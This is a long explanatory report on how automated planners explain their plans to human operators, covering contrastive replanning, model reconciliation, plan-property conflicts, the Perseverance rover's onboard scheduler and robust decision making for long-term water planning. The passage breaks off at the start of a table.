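A contrastive explanation compares the plan with the alternative the operator had in mind. Suppose the flood-response team has two vans at its depot and must deliver a generator to the hospital and blankets to a school. Driving between any two of these places takes 30 minutes and costs £30. Loading or unloading an item takes 10 minutes.

The planner minimises the time until the last delivery. Its plan sends van 1 to the hospital and van 2 to the school, so both deliveries are complete after 10 + 30 + 10 = 50 minutes. Both vans then return empty, and the four trips cost £120.

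A coordinator who wants to keep a van in reserve might ask why the plan loads the blankets onto van 2 rather than van 1. In Krarup and colleagues' method, the software adds the alternative to the original problem as a constraint, and the planner solves the new problem. The coordinator then compares the two plans and can ask another question.

The planner can satisfy the obvious constraint, "load the blankets onto van 1", by swapping the loads, so that van 1 takes the blankets to the school and van 2 takes the generator to the hospital. The new plan still uses both vans. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) reports the same swap in a similar example with two trucks.

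The constraint the coordinator needs is "don't use van 2". The planner now loads both items onto van 1 and visits the school first:

20 (load) + 30 (drive) + 10 (unload) + 30 (drive) + 10 (unload) = 100 minutes

The hospital gets its generator last, after 100 minutes. Visiting the hospital first would also take 100 minutes in total, so the planner ranked both orders equally. The coordinator asks why the school comes before the hospital, and this question adds another constraint.

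| Constraint | Generator arrives | Blankets arrive | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original plan) | 50 min | 50 min | £120 |
| Load the blankets onto van 1 | 50 min | 50 min | £120 |
| Don't use van 2 | 100 min | 60 min | £90 |
| Don't use van 2; hospital first | 60 min | 100 min | £90 |

The explanation gives the difference between the first and last rows: "Keeping van 2 at the depot saves £30, but the generator arrives 10 minutes later and the blankets 50 minutes later."

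The original plan scores better on the planner's measure, but the alternative is cheaper. If the blankets can wait, the coordinator should probably choose the alternative. Borgo and colleagues point out that an operator's suggestion may improve the plan in this way, so explaining a plan can lead to changing it.

### Where to start replanning

The software can also keep the original plan up to the operator's alternative action and replan from there. In the example, the generator is already on van 1 when the coordinator adds the blankets, so the planner can't swap the loads. It might still unload the blankets and put them on van 2, unless the software prevents it from returning to the earlier situation.

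Keeping the early steps can make the alternative look worse than it is. In another of Borgo and colleagues' examples, the original plan has a second driver walk for 60 time units to reach the trucks. When the planner replans from the operator's action, only one truck makes the deliveries, but the plan still includes a wait for the second driver and takes 186 time units. Replanning the early steps as well removes the walk and cuts the total to 104. An operator who saw only the slower version might reject a good idea because of the unnecessary walk.

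A weak search can mislead in the same way. Planners that handle times and quantities often can't guarantee the best plan. If the planner finds a 100-minute version of the operator's idea when an 80-minute version exists, the comparison makes the idea look slower than it is. The comparison can therefore show that the idea is good, but it can show that the idea is bad only if the planner always finds the best plan.

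### Correcting the operator's model

Comparing plans works well when the operator and the planner are working from the same facts but the operator can't search through as many options. The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues distinguishes this case from one in which their facts differ. A coordinator who thinks a flooded road is open will find the planner's route strange, however clearly the software compares it with others.

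Model reconciliation addresses such disagreements. The software looks for the smallest set of corrections to the operator's model of the task that makes the planner's plan optimal in that model. Let π be the plan, which is already optimal in the planner's model, M the operator's model and E the set of corrections. C(π, M) is the cost of the plan in a model, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in it. The software looks for the smallest E for which

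C(π, M + E) = C\*(M + E)

Suppose the van's 30-minute route to the hospital crosses a temporary bridge. The coordinator doesn't know about the bridge and expects the van to take the riverside road, which normally takes 20 minutes but is under water. Both models include a hill road that takes 40 minutes. The planner's model also includes the school car park's closure, which the coordinator hasn't heard about.

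| Corrections | Bridge route in the coordinator's model | Fastest route in that model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | 20 min |
| The bridge is open | 30 min | 20 min |
| The riverside road is under water | Impossible | 40 min |
| Both | 30 min | 30 min |

Both facts are necessary, and the car park is irrelevant. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), which introduced the method, calls the result a minimally complete explanation.

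New information can undo such an explanation. The coordinator might later hear that a new tunnel has cut the drive on the hill road to 25 minutes, which would make the bridge look like a poor choice again. If the tunnel is too low for the van, including the tunnel's height in the explanation would have prevented the confusion. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls an explanation monotonic if no further fact from the planner's model can make the plan look wrong. Monotonic explanations are more robust but usually longer.

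### Choosing a plan that needs less explanation

The planner can also choose a plan closer to what the operator expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches by minimising

number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan

where α sets how much extra cost counts. The bridge route needs two corrections and has no extra cost, so it scores 2. The hill road takes 10 minutes longer but needs only one correction, that the riverside road is under water, so it scores 1 + 10α. The planner chooses the hill road if α is below 0.1.

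Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot in a damaged building, supervised by a commander who had an outdated map. The robot's best route required three corrections to the map, one for a blocked passage and two for new openings. A worse route, on which the robot had to clear rubble, required only one.

This can save time when the connection to a robot is slow. But the hill road looks optimal to the coordinator only because nobody has told them about the bridge. An operator with hours to decide would probably want to know about a faster route, even if it takes another sentence to explain.

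Chakraborti and colleagues then tested the trade-off with 27 people who played the commander. Each person saw 12 maps, each with a plan, judged whether the plan was optimal, and could ask for an explanation. Some plans were optimal for the robot, some were optimal on the commander's map, and others were a compromise.

| Plan | Average corrections to explain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
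| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Optimal on the commander's map | None | 16 |

If these averages described a single map, the planner would choose the robot's optimal plan for α above 0.5, the plan the commander expected for α below about 0.13, and the compromise in between.

Compromise plans had shorter explanations than the robot's optimal plans, but people asked for explanations about as often, since both kinds of plan looked wrong on their map. They asked significantly less often when the plan was optimal on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time.

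The scoring encouraged caution. Participants gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation, so a request was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 7 percentage points. The researchers also threatened a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible plan, but they included no impossible plans, so the study can't show whether the explanations help people reject them. It also included only 25 cases with a compromise and 40 with a plan that was optimal on the commander's map.

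The method assumes that the software has an accurate copy of the operator's model and that the operator can find the optimal plan in that model. People asked for explanations even when plans were already optimal on their maps, which suggests that expecting them to find the optimal plan is unrealistic. The software usually doesn't have an accurate copy of the operator's model either. If its copy wrongly includes the flood, the software will mention only the bridge, and the coordinator, who hasn't heard about the flood, will still prefer the riverside road.

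Finding the smallest explanation can also take a long time. Two differences between the models give four possible sets of corrections, but ten give 1,024, and testing each set means solving a new planning problem. In one test with a robot bartender, the search took 19 seconds with two differences and 93 minutes with ten.

### Which goals exclude one another

Contrastive replanning gives the operator one alternative plan at a time, while plan-property dependencies cover all possible plans at once and show which goals can't be achieved together. A plan property is anything that is either true or false of a plan, such as "the generator reaches the hospital" or "the van visits the hospital first".

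Suppose the team has only one van, which must be back at the depot within 130 minutes. The team now also has to deliver a pump to a substation, 30 minutes from each of the other places. Making two deliveries and returning to the depot takes exactly 130 minutes, while a third delivery would bring the total to 180. If the coordinator asks why the plan leaves out the pump, the answer is that delivering it would mean not delivering either the generator or the blankets.

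To produce such answers, the software looks for minimal unsolvable goal subsets. No plan can achieve all the goals in such a subset, but removing any one goal makes the rest achievable. The three deliveries form such a subset. If "hospital first" is added, the set is still unsolvable but no longer minimal, because the deliveries conflict even without it.

Eifler and Hoffmann's example has two trucks with limited fuel, 11 desirable properties and ten minimal conflicts. One of these conflicts explains why a plan uses the road between the packing station and the café. If the plan avoided that road, the same truck couldn't carry packages 0 and 2. The software doesn't need to know how much the user values each property, which helps when people are still making up their minds.

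In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations with 100 online participants in each of three tasks, which were delivering packages, organising a family's afternoon and planning a Mars rover's activities. Participants had up to 30 minutes to choose which goals to enforce, receive a plan and try again. Each goal was worth points, and a higher total earned a larger bonus. Half of the participants could ask why a plan missed a goal or why no plan existed.

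In the family task, people who could ask questions found significantly better plans throughout. In the delivery task, their advantage became significant after 15 minutes. In the rover task, the overall difference was not significant, although people who had used the tool before seemed to benefit more. The explanations may have been harder to use in the rover task because it had 102 minimal conflicts, compared with 25 in the family task and 37 in the delivery task.

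Part of the advantage may come from participant selection. The study excluded people who could ask questions but never did, and couldn't make the same exclusion in the other group, so the people left in the question-asking group may have been more engaged. The exclusion also means the result doesn't cover operators who never open an explanation and so gain nothing from it.

The software calculated every conflict before the test began, so participants didn't have to wait for a new planning run after each question. This takes a lot of computing, because 15 properties have 32,768 possible combinations, though the software can skip many of them. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler and colleagues found that calculating all the conflicts was reasonably feasible for standard test problems, and that answering a single question was much more efficient. Eifler and colleagues later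 introduced much faster algorithms in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*. But if the operator thinks of a new property during the review, the software has to analyse its conflicts too.

The same approach can show why a scheduler left an activity out, but finding the available near-optimal plans requires a different search.

### When there is no plan

A planner can easily answer "Why can't you do that?" when an action lacks something it needs, such as a van at the depot. The question is harder to answer when every step is possible but no sequence of steps reaches the goal.

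If the northern corridor closes before take-off, drone B has to fly south both ways, which breaks the 20 per cent battery rule. One way to explain the failure is to list the smallest set of conflicting facts: the 26-minute flight, the 30-minute battery and the 20 per cent rule. Another is to give a change that would make the problem solvable, such as a battery that lasts 32.5 minutes. The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues calls this an excuse.

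The drone is a hybrid system, which combines separate choices, such as north or south, with quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends contrastive explanation to such systems. The thesis covers eight kinds of question, including why the plan uses an action at all, why the action comes so early and why the plan isn't shorter. It also applies model reconciliation to problems without a solution, and explains why the goal can't be reached by identifying minimal sets of conflicting constraints, like the one for the drone.

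For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. When a planner returns nothing, the problem may be impossible or the search may have missed a solution. Sarwar proposes a bounded analysis that can prove no plan exists within a set limit. An interface should therefore distinguish "no plan exists within this limit" from "the planner found no plan". In the second case, an operator with hours left could let the search run longer or try another planner.

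### RADAR: checking the operator's own plan

RADAR is a planning assistant that checks the plans fire commanders write. Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues designed it this way because giving a planner a complete model of the world is very difficult and the commander may be responsible for the result (*Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning*, 2016).

RADAR looks for landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. For a small fire, it finds that any plan needs either big or small fire engines, and shows this before the commander chooses an action. If the commander tries to send more big engines than are available, it flags the shortage, and the commander can request more. In a survey of seven people, six felt in control of the planning. Four wanted alerts to stop a faulty plan from going out, while the other three preferred warnings they could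 override.

*RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that can also repair a plan, complete it and explain its suggestions through model reconciliation. Because fire chiefs are hard to recruit, the researchers tested a related system, iPass, which helps university students plan their degrees by choosing courses and a supervising committee that meet the university's rules.

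The study divided 56 students into four groups. All could check whether a finished plan was valid. One group also had a tool that pointed out specific errors, another had a tool that suggested courses, a third had both, and the fourth had neither. Students with both tools finished significantly faster than those with neither. Having only one of them made no significant difference. In their comments, students preferred the tool that pointed out errors because it helped when they were stuck. They often deleted suggested courses, probably because the software didn't know their preferences.

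Students with suggestions could also ask for an explanation, but rarely did. They averaged 0.14 requests in the group with only suggestions and 0.91 in the group with both tools. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether explanations help people who read them.

The explanations may also have been too long to appeal to students. The software had no information about what each student knew, so its explanations covered every relevant rule for the actions in the plan, as if the student knew none of them. Shorter explanations took too long to calculate. Grover and colleagues conclude that personalised explanations need an accurate model of the user.

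### Asking in ordinary language

Most of these tools limit what people can ask. In Eifler and Hoffmann's tool, for example, users without technical training choose from properties that someone else has prepared. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes an interface that accepts questions in ordinary language. A language model translates the question into a formal one, other software calculates which goals conflict, and a language model puts the result into words. Users can then ask follow-up questions. In a study of people with no special training, the researchers compared this interface with one based on fixed templates. They measured what participants thought of it and whether it helped them complete a planning task.

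The language model doesn't have to solve the planning problem, because the planner does the calculation separately, but it can still mistranslate the question. If the coordinator types "Can we manage with one van?" and the language model turns this into "load the blankets onto van 1", the planner will return the plan with the swapped loads. The coordinator might then read that the change makes no difference to time or cost, and may not notice that this reply, though correct for the constraint, doesn't answer the question. The interface could reduce this risk by displaying the constraint in fixed wording before it starts the planner.

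Replanning time limits how many questions an operator can ask, and faster typing doesn't shorten it. An operator with two hours can ask about 17 questions if each takes five minutes to replan and two to read and consider, but only three if replanning takes half an hour.

### When the planner's model is wrong

All of these methods calculate their answers from the planner's model. Suppose the temporary bridge can carry only 3.5 tonnes, the loaded van weighs 5 tonnes, and nobody has entered the limit into the model. When the coordinator asks why the van doesn't take the hill road, the software correctly calculates that this would take 10 minutes longer, which makes a plan that would fail look well justified.

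Model reconciliation can do more harm here because it treats every difference between the planner's model and the operator's as the operator's mistake. If the coordinator knows about the weight limit, the smallest explanation of the bridge route will include the false correction that no such limit exists.

RADAR lets the commander accept or reject each correction separately. In one of Grover and colleagues' examples, the software's model requires the commander to alert the fire chief before sending either rescuers or big engines. The commander accepts this for rescuers but not for big engines, and RADAR replans with the changed rules. This helps only if the commander is right, so it would be sensible to check changes to important rules with someone else first.

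Operators may also need to ask about the planner's model directly. When Eifler, Brandao and colleagues asked people who had received no explanations what explanations they would have liked, 14 per cent of the answers were about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. Contrasting two plans doesn't answer such questions unless one of the plans uses the rule.

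A technique that Fox and colleagues describe for deciding when to replan could also help before approval. The software lists the fixed facts that the plan's actions depend on and watches for changes to them. For the van, the list would include the connection across the temporary bridge. With an hour to spare, the coordinator could phone someone at the bridge to check that it's open. The missing weight limit wouldn't be on the list, so the coordinator would also have to ask whether anything could stop this van from crossing.

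## Scheduling a Mars rover's day

The engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who operate the Perseverance rover can't step in as the coordinator could by phoning the bridge or calling the van back after it left. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, by Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), explains that limited communication forces them to send instructions for one or more Martian days, or sols, at a time. They see the results afterwards.

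Rover operators have one working shift to make their decisions. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that a one-sol plan takes them under six hours on average. The rover then runs its own planner, which can change the schedule many times a day without human approval.

### From fixed times to constraints

On most earlier rovers, people built the schedule by hand and gave every activity a fixed start time. An activity that ran late could cancel the next one, so they allowed extra time for each. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) reports that activities on Curiosity, Perseverance's predecessor, took on average 28 per cent less time than predicted. At that rate, an activity with an hour reserved finishes after about 43 minutes, and the rover waits 17 minutes for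 the next. An idle but awake rover uses more energy than its power source generates, so the battery drains during the wait and charges only while the rover sleeps.

Perseverance's team uses two schedulers with the same core algorithm. The ground scheduler, Copilot, has added naps and heating to the daily plans since the landing in February 2021. The onboard planner has been in regular use since 5 October 2023. The team now sends it a list of activities with constraints, and it chooses the times. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a science session that can run between 11:30 and 13:30, should take 53 minutes and needs a warm mast and camera.

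Both schedulers take the activities in order of priority. For each one, they find the times that satisfy its constraints, check that the rover can be awake and warm enough, and choose a time. They never backtrack, meaning they don't move or remove an activity they have already placed in that run.

Scheduling activities in priority order can leave out one that would have fitted. Suppose a rock survey needs the rover's arm for an hour between 9 and 11, and a drill check needs it for an hour between 9 and 10. If the survey has the higher priority, the scheduler places it at 9 and leaves out the drill check. Moving the survey to 10 would make room for both, but the scheduler doesn't go back and move activities it has already placed.

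The engineers accepted this weakness because the rover's processor is slow and is shared by about 90 software tasks. A scheduling run took six seconds on average in the first year (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). Copilot runs on much faster computers and could backtrack, but its schedule would then predict the rover's actions less accurately.

### Finding the step at which an activity fails

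When Copilot leaves an activity out, the team can open Crosscheck, a tool that shows the schedule at every step. It analyses how the scheduler built the schedule to answer a contrastive question, "Why isn't this activity in the plan?" Agrawal and colleagues focused on missing activities because, when an activity appears in the wrong place, people can usually work out which constraint they forgot.

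Crosscheck first looks for the earliest step at which the activity would have failed. Suppose the activity is 17th in the priority order. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with the activity placed earlier in the order, and halves the range of possible steps each time:

1. After the first 8 activities, it fits.
2. After 12, it fails.
3. After 10, it fits.
4. After 11, it fails.

The 11th activity therefore took the last suitable place. Four runs were enough to search 17 possible steps. The team now knows that changing activities 12 to 16 won't help. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) lists three possible repairs: change the constraints on the 11th activity, on the activities before it, or on the one that failed.

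The search relies on the assumption that an activity that fails at one step will also fail at every later step. This is usually true because each activity the scheduler places uses time, energy or equipment. Some activities depend on others, so Crosscheck ignores a dependency until the trial includes the activities that could satisfy it. Shared heating could still cause an exception. If an activity fails for lack of energy and the next one in the order warms the same motors, the failed activity might then fit, and the search could miss the earliest failure.

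### Finding the constraints that conflict

Crosscheck next looks for the smallest set of constraints with no time in common. Suppose a 30-minute activity needs the rover's arm, and the rest of the plan leaves these possibilities:

| Time | Time windows | Energy | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Allowed | Enough | In use |
| 12–13 | Not allowed | Enough | Free |
| 14–15 | Allowed | Too little | Free |

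Crosscheck tests each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three:

- Each constraint alone leaves two possible hours.
- The time windows and energy overlap at 9–10, energy and the arm at 12–13, and the time windows and the arm at 14–15. Each overlap is long enough for a 30-minute activity.
- All three never overlap.

Any two of the three constraints are compatible, so only all three together explain the failure. The explanation also shows that the team can solve the problem by changing any one of them. They could free the arm at 9, allow the activity at 12 or save energy for 14.

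The example treats energy like the other constraints, but Perseverance's scheduler checks it in a second phase. The energy an activity needs depends on how long the rover must stay awake and how much heating it requires. In the example, the scheduler would first find that the time windows and the arm's availability overlap at 14–15, then reject that hour because the battery would run too low. Crosscheck would report only the lack of energy. This is correct but less helpful than the three-way explanation, because it omits that the rover has enough energy at 12, when the arm is also free. The team would have to notice this on Crosscheck's timelines.

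The search can become slow as the number of constraints grows. With n constraints there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and Crosscheck recalculates the overlaps for each one instead of saving them. The worst-case cost is therefore

O(n × 2ⁿ)

which means that the work grows in proportion to n × 2ⁿ. For 20 constraints, this is about 21 million. Crosscheck avoids such numbers by first merging the constraints into seven types, such as time windows, equipment and communication passes. For seven, n × 2ⁿ is only 896. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never found a smallest conflict with more than three constraints, so Crosscheck had to test at most 7 + 21 + 35 = 63 combinations. They mention a more efficient algorithm, QUICKXPLAIN, but this part of Crosscheck was not slow enough to need it.

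Crosscheck stops searching at the smallest size of conflict it finds. If two constraints conflict, it reports them without looking for a separate conflict among three others, so the team may fix one problem and discover another on the next run.

Someone also has to decide which constraint to change. In one of Yelamanchili and colleagues' examples, an activity's time window conflicts with a communication pass. Science planners can't move the pass, so they would change the time window. Crosscheck doesn't make this choice for them, though Agrawal and colleagues planned to add explicit suggestions.

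Energy failures often have no single cause, because many activities drain the battery over the day. For these failures, Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy so far, largest first. In Agrawal and colleagues' example, preheating for driving and for the arm accounts for about 92 per cent of the energy listed. Someone looking only at the science activities would miss this. But the list can also include energy use that no longer matters. If the battery was full at noon, energy used before then can't have caused a shortage at three.

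### What users understood

Science planners tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions during its development. Agrawal and colleagues report that feedback was positive and that users could usually tell what to change from the note attached to the failed activity. People without a background in scheduling found some terms unfamiliar, such as "valid intervals" for the times that satisfy a constraint. They also needed to know that the scheduler works in priority order, so new users would need more training.

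This is the developers' own summary, and it includes no figures for how often users found the right repair or how long they took. The team was still using Crosscheck in 2025, which suggests it is useful in daily work, but nobody appears to have compared planning with and without it.

Explaining individual failures did not prepare operators for everything the planner does. About nine times out of ten, it starts an activity as early as the constraints allow, even if a later start would use less energy. Hazelrig and colleagues report that this might surprise people who expect the rover to choose a time that reduces heating or time awake. The engineers recommend teaching operators about this behavior and giving them a ground tool that saves energy by adjusting the time windows. Knowing how the planner chooses start times is engineering transparency in Zou's sense, and operators need to learn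 it only once.

### What the rover sends back

Once the plan is on Mars, the onboard planner runs again whenever the rover wakes or an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. It also runs on a timer. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports an average of about 16 scheduling cycles per sol, with a range of 5 to 55. Between cycles, a separate controller checks about once a second whether it can start the next activity early or has to delay it.

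A full record of the onboard planner's decisions would use too much of the rover's limited capacity for sending data, so the rover sends a summary with a snapshot of the whole schedule, the state of each activity, and the conditions at the start and end of scheduling. If engineers need to know why the planner made a choice, they load the starting conditions into a tool called test_gen and rerun the onboard scheduling code on Earth. The tool records every step and reconstructs the planner's projections of energy, power and equipment use.

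The rerun is more reliable than the decision tree in TAPAS, which only imitated the planner it explained. It should produce the same decisions as long as the code and starting conditions are the same. But it may not reproduce the small changes the controller makes between cycles, so the team also needs to know when each activity actually started and ended.

### Before uplink and after downlink

Connell and colleagues describe different tools for two stages of rover operations. The team can still change anything in the plan before sending it to Mars (uplink). Once data has come back (downlink), the team needs to know what happened and what condition the rover is in.

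| | Before uplink | After downlink |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Will the activities fit, and is the plan safe? | What did the rover do, and what state is it in? |
| Schedule | Copilot's predicted times | An "as-run" plan with times from the latest data |
| Missing activity | Crosscheck shows which constraints conflict | Rover data shows whether it failed, and a rerun can show why |
| Energy and temperature | Forecasts | Measurements |
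| Later changes | A simulator runs the flight software on the expected conditions | A dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the day |

The as-run plan, a record of what the rover did, is new. When every activity had a fixed time, the team could treat the original plan as a good enough record of the day. Now the actual order and times can differ greatly from the ground schedule, so software corrects a copy of the plan to match them. The team also starts the next simulation from the latest schedule, so a mistake about what happened yesterday could carry over into tomorrow's plan.

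The simulator uses the real flight software, but it can't predict the day exactly because it relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge. An activity that takes longer on Mars than in the simulation can also trigger rescheduling at a different moment. Gaines and colleagues described a prototype that simulated many possible days to show operators the range of outcomes. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the team instead chose to simulate the most likely day and react to real problems.

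They argue that the constraints leave few ways for a day to unfold, and that the team doesn't write plans in which the rover might either drive or drill. The choice seems reasonable with only six hours to plan. A bad schedule is also more likely to result in a lost activity than a lost rover, because the automatic protections against human command errors also apply to the planner. The drawback is that operators see one predicted day but not how much it could vary.

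That prediction is also consistently conservative about energy. The team can mark activities as optional, so that the rover carries them out only if it has enough time and energy. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the ground forecast leaves these activities out of its energy total, and that the rover can often run them even when the forecast would have ruled them out. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), a report on two years of operations, gives an informal count over more than 300 sols, in which 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7 per cent to the rover's other activities. Some of this work would have been lost if operators had planned only what the forecast allowed.

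### What the team hides

The engineers also had to decide which details operators did not need. Heating is the most complicated part of the planner. The rover may drop an activity with a narrow time window if the motors take longer to warm than predicted. So when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the planning software adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier and makes the rover wake and warm up sooner. Hazelrig and colleagues preferred adding the helper activity to teaching the whole team how the flight software handles heat.

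Users can't see other workarounds for heating, and Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the rover sometimes seems to disobey the laws of physics as a result. The project also uses three power models that nobody has fully reconciled. As with the hidden software on the 737 MAX, this becomes a problem when something goes wrong. Operators then need the underlying data and a specialist who can interpret it, even if the daily display leaves that data out.

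For about the first six months, the team had an expert on the onboard planner in the room to check plans before uplink and prepare the as-run plan after downlink (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). More than 150 staff had also taken part in a seven-session course. At first, the team added constraints that kept activities in their planned order, so the rover could only start them earlier or later. Once operators were used to the system, the team allowed reordering and optional activities.

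By 25 September 2025, the onboard planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols, and Chien reports that no anomaly had forced the team to return to fixed times. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new system by March 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six involved failed activities, and the team caught far more problems on the ground than on the rover.

These figures come from the people who built and run the system, and they can't show how much explanations contributed to its success. Testing probably contributed more to safety than explanations did. Parjan and Gaines argue in *In OBP We Trust* (2024) that operators' trust has to come from thorough testing because the planner acts without their immediate oversight. Reich and Chien report 182 completed test cases and 59 problem reports from testing. According to Waldram, operators came to trust the planner once they were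 used to the constraints, developers had checked that the ground software encoded those constraints correctly, and the rover was saving time and energy.

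## Plans for years or decades: finding the futures in which a plan fails

The rover team finds out the next day whether a schedule worked, so it can learn from experience when to trust the planner. The directors of a water company can't learn this way from a thirty-year investment plan, though they have time to read hundreds of pages about it.

Suppose the planner recommends a new reservoir in year 10. It can explain this to a director by showing its forecast, in which demand overtakes supply in year 12. That explains the recommendation correctly but is little use if the forecast is wrong. *Strategic Positioning in Tactical Scenario Planning* (Whitacre, Abbass and colleagues, 2009) points out that when the range of possible futures is wide, even the most probable one is not very likely. The director would learn more from seeing what the plan assumes and which of those assumptions, if false,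 would make it fail.

Whitacre and colleagues, who study military planning, argue that short-term planners can usually attach meaningful probabilities to the futures they consider, but long-term planners often can't. The usual name for the long-term problem is deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, say that it exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

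- which model describes how the system works, such as how a warmer climate affects the river
- how probable the different values of important factors are, such as growth in demand
- how to value the outcomes, such as whether a dry riverbed is worse than higher bills

More time to read does not resolve any of these three disagreements. A single forecast hides them, because someone has to settle them all before the planner can calculate anything.

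### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed their alternative, robust decision making, at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Instead of asking what will happen and finding the best plan for it, they start with a plan and look for the futures in which it does badly. For the water company, the method would go like this:

1. **Frame the problem.** The company, its customers and the environmental regulator list what the company can do (policy levers, L), what it can't control (exogenous uncertainties, X), how they will judge the results (measures, M) and how all these may be related (R). Analysts call this an XLRM framework.
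2. **Propose a plan**, such as building the reservoir in year 10.
3. **Simulate it in many futures.** Each future is one combination of assumptions, such as a 12 per cent fall in river flow and a 20 per cent rise in demand. Lempert and colleagues recommend using hundreds to millions.
4. **Find where it fails**, for example by having to ration water.
5. **Revise the plan** to deal with those failures, and test it again.

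The simulations have to vary the assumptions together. Suppose the reservoir plan fails whenever the percentage fall in river flow and the percentage rise in demand add up to more than about 40. The plan then works if flow falls by 25 per cent or demand rises by 25 per cent, but fails if both happen. Someone who tested these changes one at a time would conclude that the plan was safe. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) criticises studies that rely on one-at-a-time changes or a few narratives for missing effects that compound.

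The aim is a robust plan, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. One way to measure this is regret:

regret = cost of the plan in a future − cost of the best available plan in that future

Suppose there are three plans and two futures, with these invented costs, including the damage from shortages:

| Plan | Cost if mild | Cost if dry | Regret if mild | Regret if dry |
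|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir only | £100m | £300m | 0 | £140m |
| Reservoir and pipeline | £140m | £160m | £40m | 0 |
| Reservoir now, pipeline if needed | £110m | £180m | £10m | £20m |

The regret of the plan in the last row never exceeds £20m, though the plan is not the best in either future. It is adaptive, meaning it changes in response to new information. Lempert and colleagues found that robust plans are often adaptive.

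The adaptive plan has the lowest expected cost if the probability of the dry future is between about 8 and 60 per cent. A director who puts that probability at 15 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent can therefore vote for the same plan without settling their argument. But they still have to agree that the company could build the pipeline in time once the river began to fall.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on global economic development and the environment over the 21st century. RAND experts stood in for groups with different views, and a simple simulation called Wonderland generated the futures. No strategy with fixed near-term policies was robust. The team then tried setting environmental milestones, but a strategy that allowed no increase in environmental damage did badly in some futures. The most promising strategy set ten-year milestones, adjusted policy every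 year to meet them, and relaxed them if the cost became too high. It performed well in a wide range of futures when judged by four sets of values.

The team then asked the experts to imagine surprises that would break with current trends, added these to the simulation and tested the strategy again. The strategy still did badly in some futures. The team ended by describing the bet that decision-makers would be making by not protecting themselves against those futures. Lempert and colleagues stress that this was a demonstration, without the detail or public participation that a real policy would require.

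### Describing the failures with a box

Testing a plan in 1,000 futures might produce a list of 200 failures, which a board can't use directly. Analysts can use scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert set out in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), to look for a short description of what the failures have in common. A scenario in this method is a set of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*). In ordinary scenario planning, people usually write the scenarios first and then test the policy against them.

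Analysts mostly use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), according to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026). PRIM searches for a box, a range of values for each of a few factors, such as "river flow falls by more than 17 per cent and demand rises by more than 17 per cent".

Suppose the company's analysts test the reservoir plan in 1,000 futures, with river flow falling by anything from 0 to 30 per cent and demand rising by 0 to 30 per cent. They also vary other factors, such as when the reservoir opens. The plan fails in 200 futures. PRIM would then proceed as follows:

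1. It starts with a box that contains all 1,000 futures, of which 20 per cent are failures.
2. It tries cutting a thin slice, such as a tenth of the futures, from either end of each factor's range. Cutting the 100 futures with the smallest fall in river flow removes no failures, so the share of failures rises to 200 ÷ 900 = 22 per cent. Cutting the 100 with the largest fall removes about 60 failures, so the share drops to 16 per cent. PRIM makes whichever cut raises the share most.
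3. It repeats this with the futures that are left. About 16 cuts reduce 1,000 futures to around 180.
4. It tries adding thin slices back, in case an earlier cut went too far.

The final box contains 180 futures, and the plan fails in 150 of them. Analysts judge a box by three criteria. Coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains:

coverage = 150 ÷ 200 = 75 per cent

Density is the share of futures in the box that are failures:

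density = 150 ÷ 180 = 83 per cent

Interpretability is how easily people can understand the box. Analysts usually judge it by counting the boxes and the factors they restrict. This box restricts two factors, so one sentence can describe it. The plan fails in only 50 of the 820 futures outside the box, or 6 per cent.

Improving one criterion usually makes another worse. Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, explains that the algorithm therefore offers its users many boxes and leaves the choice to them. For the reservoir plan, the options might include these:

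| Box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
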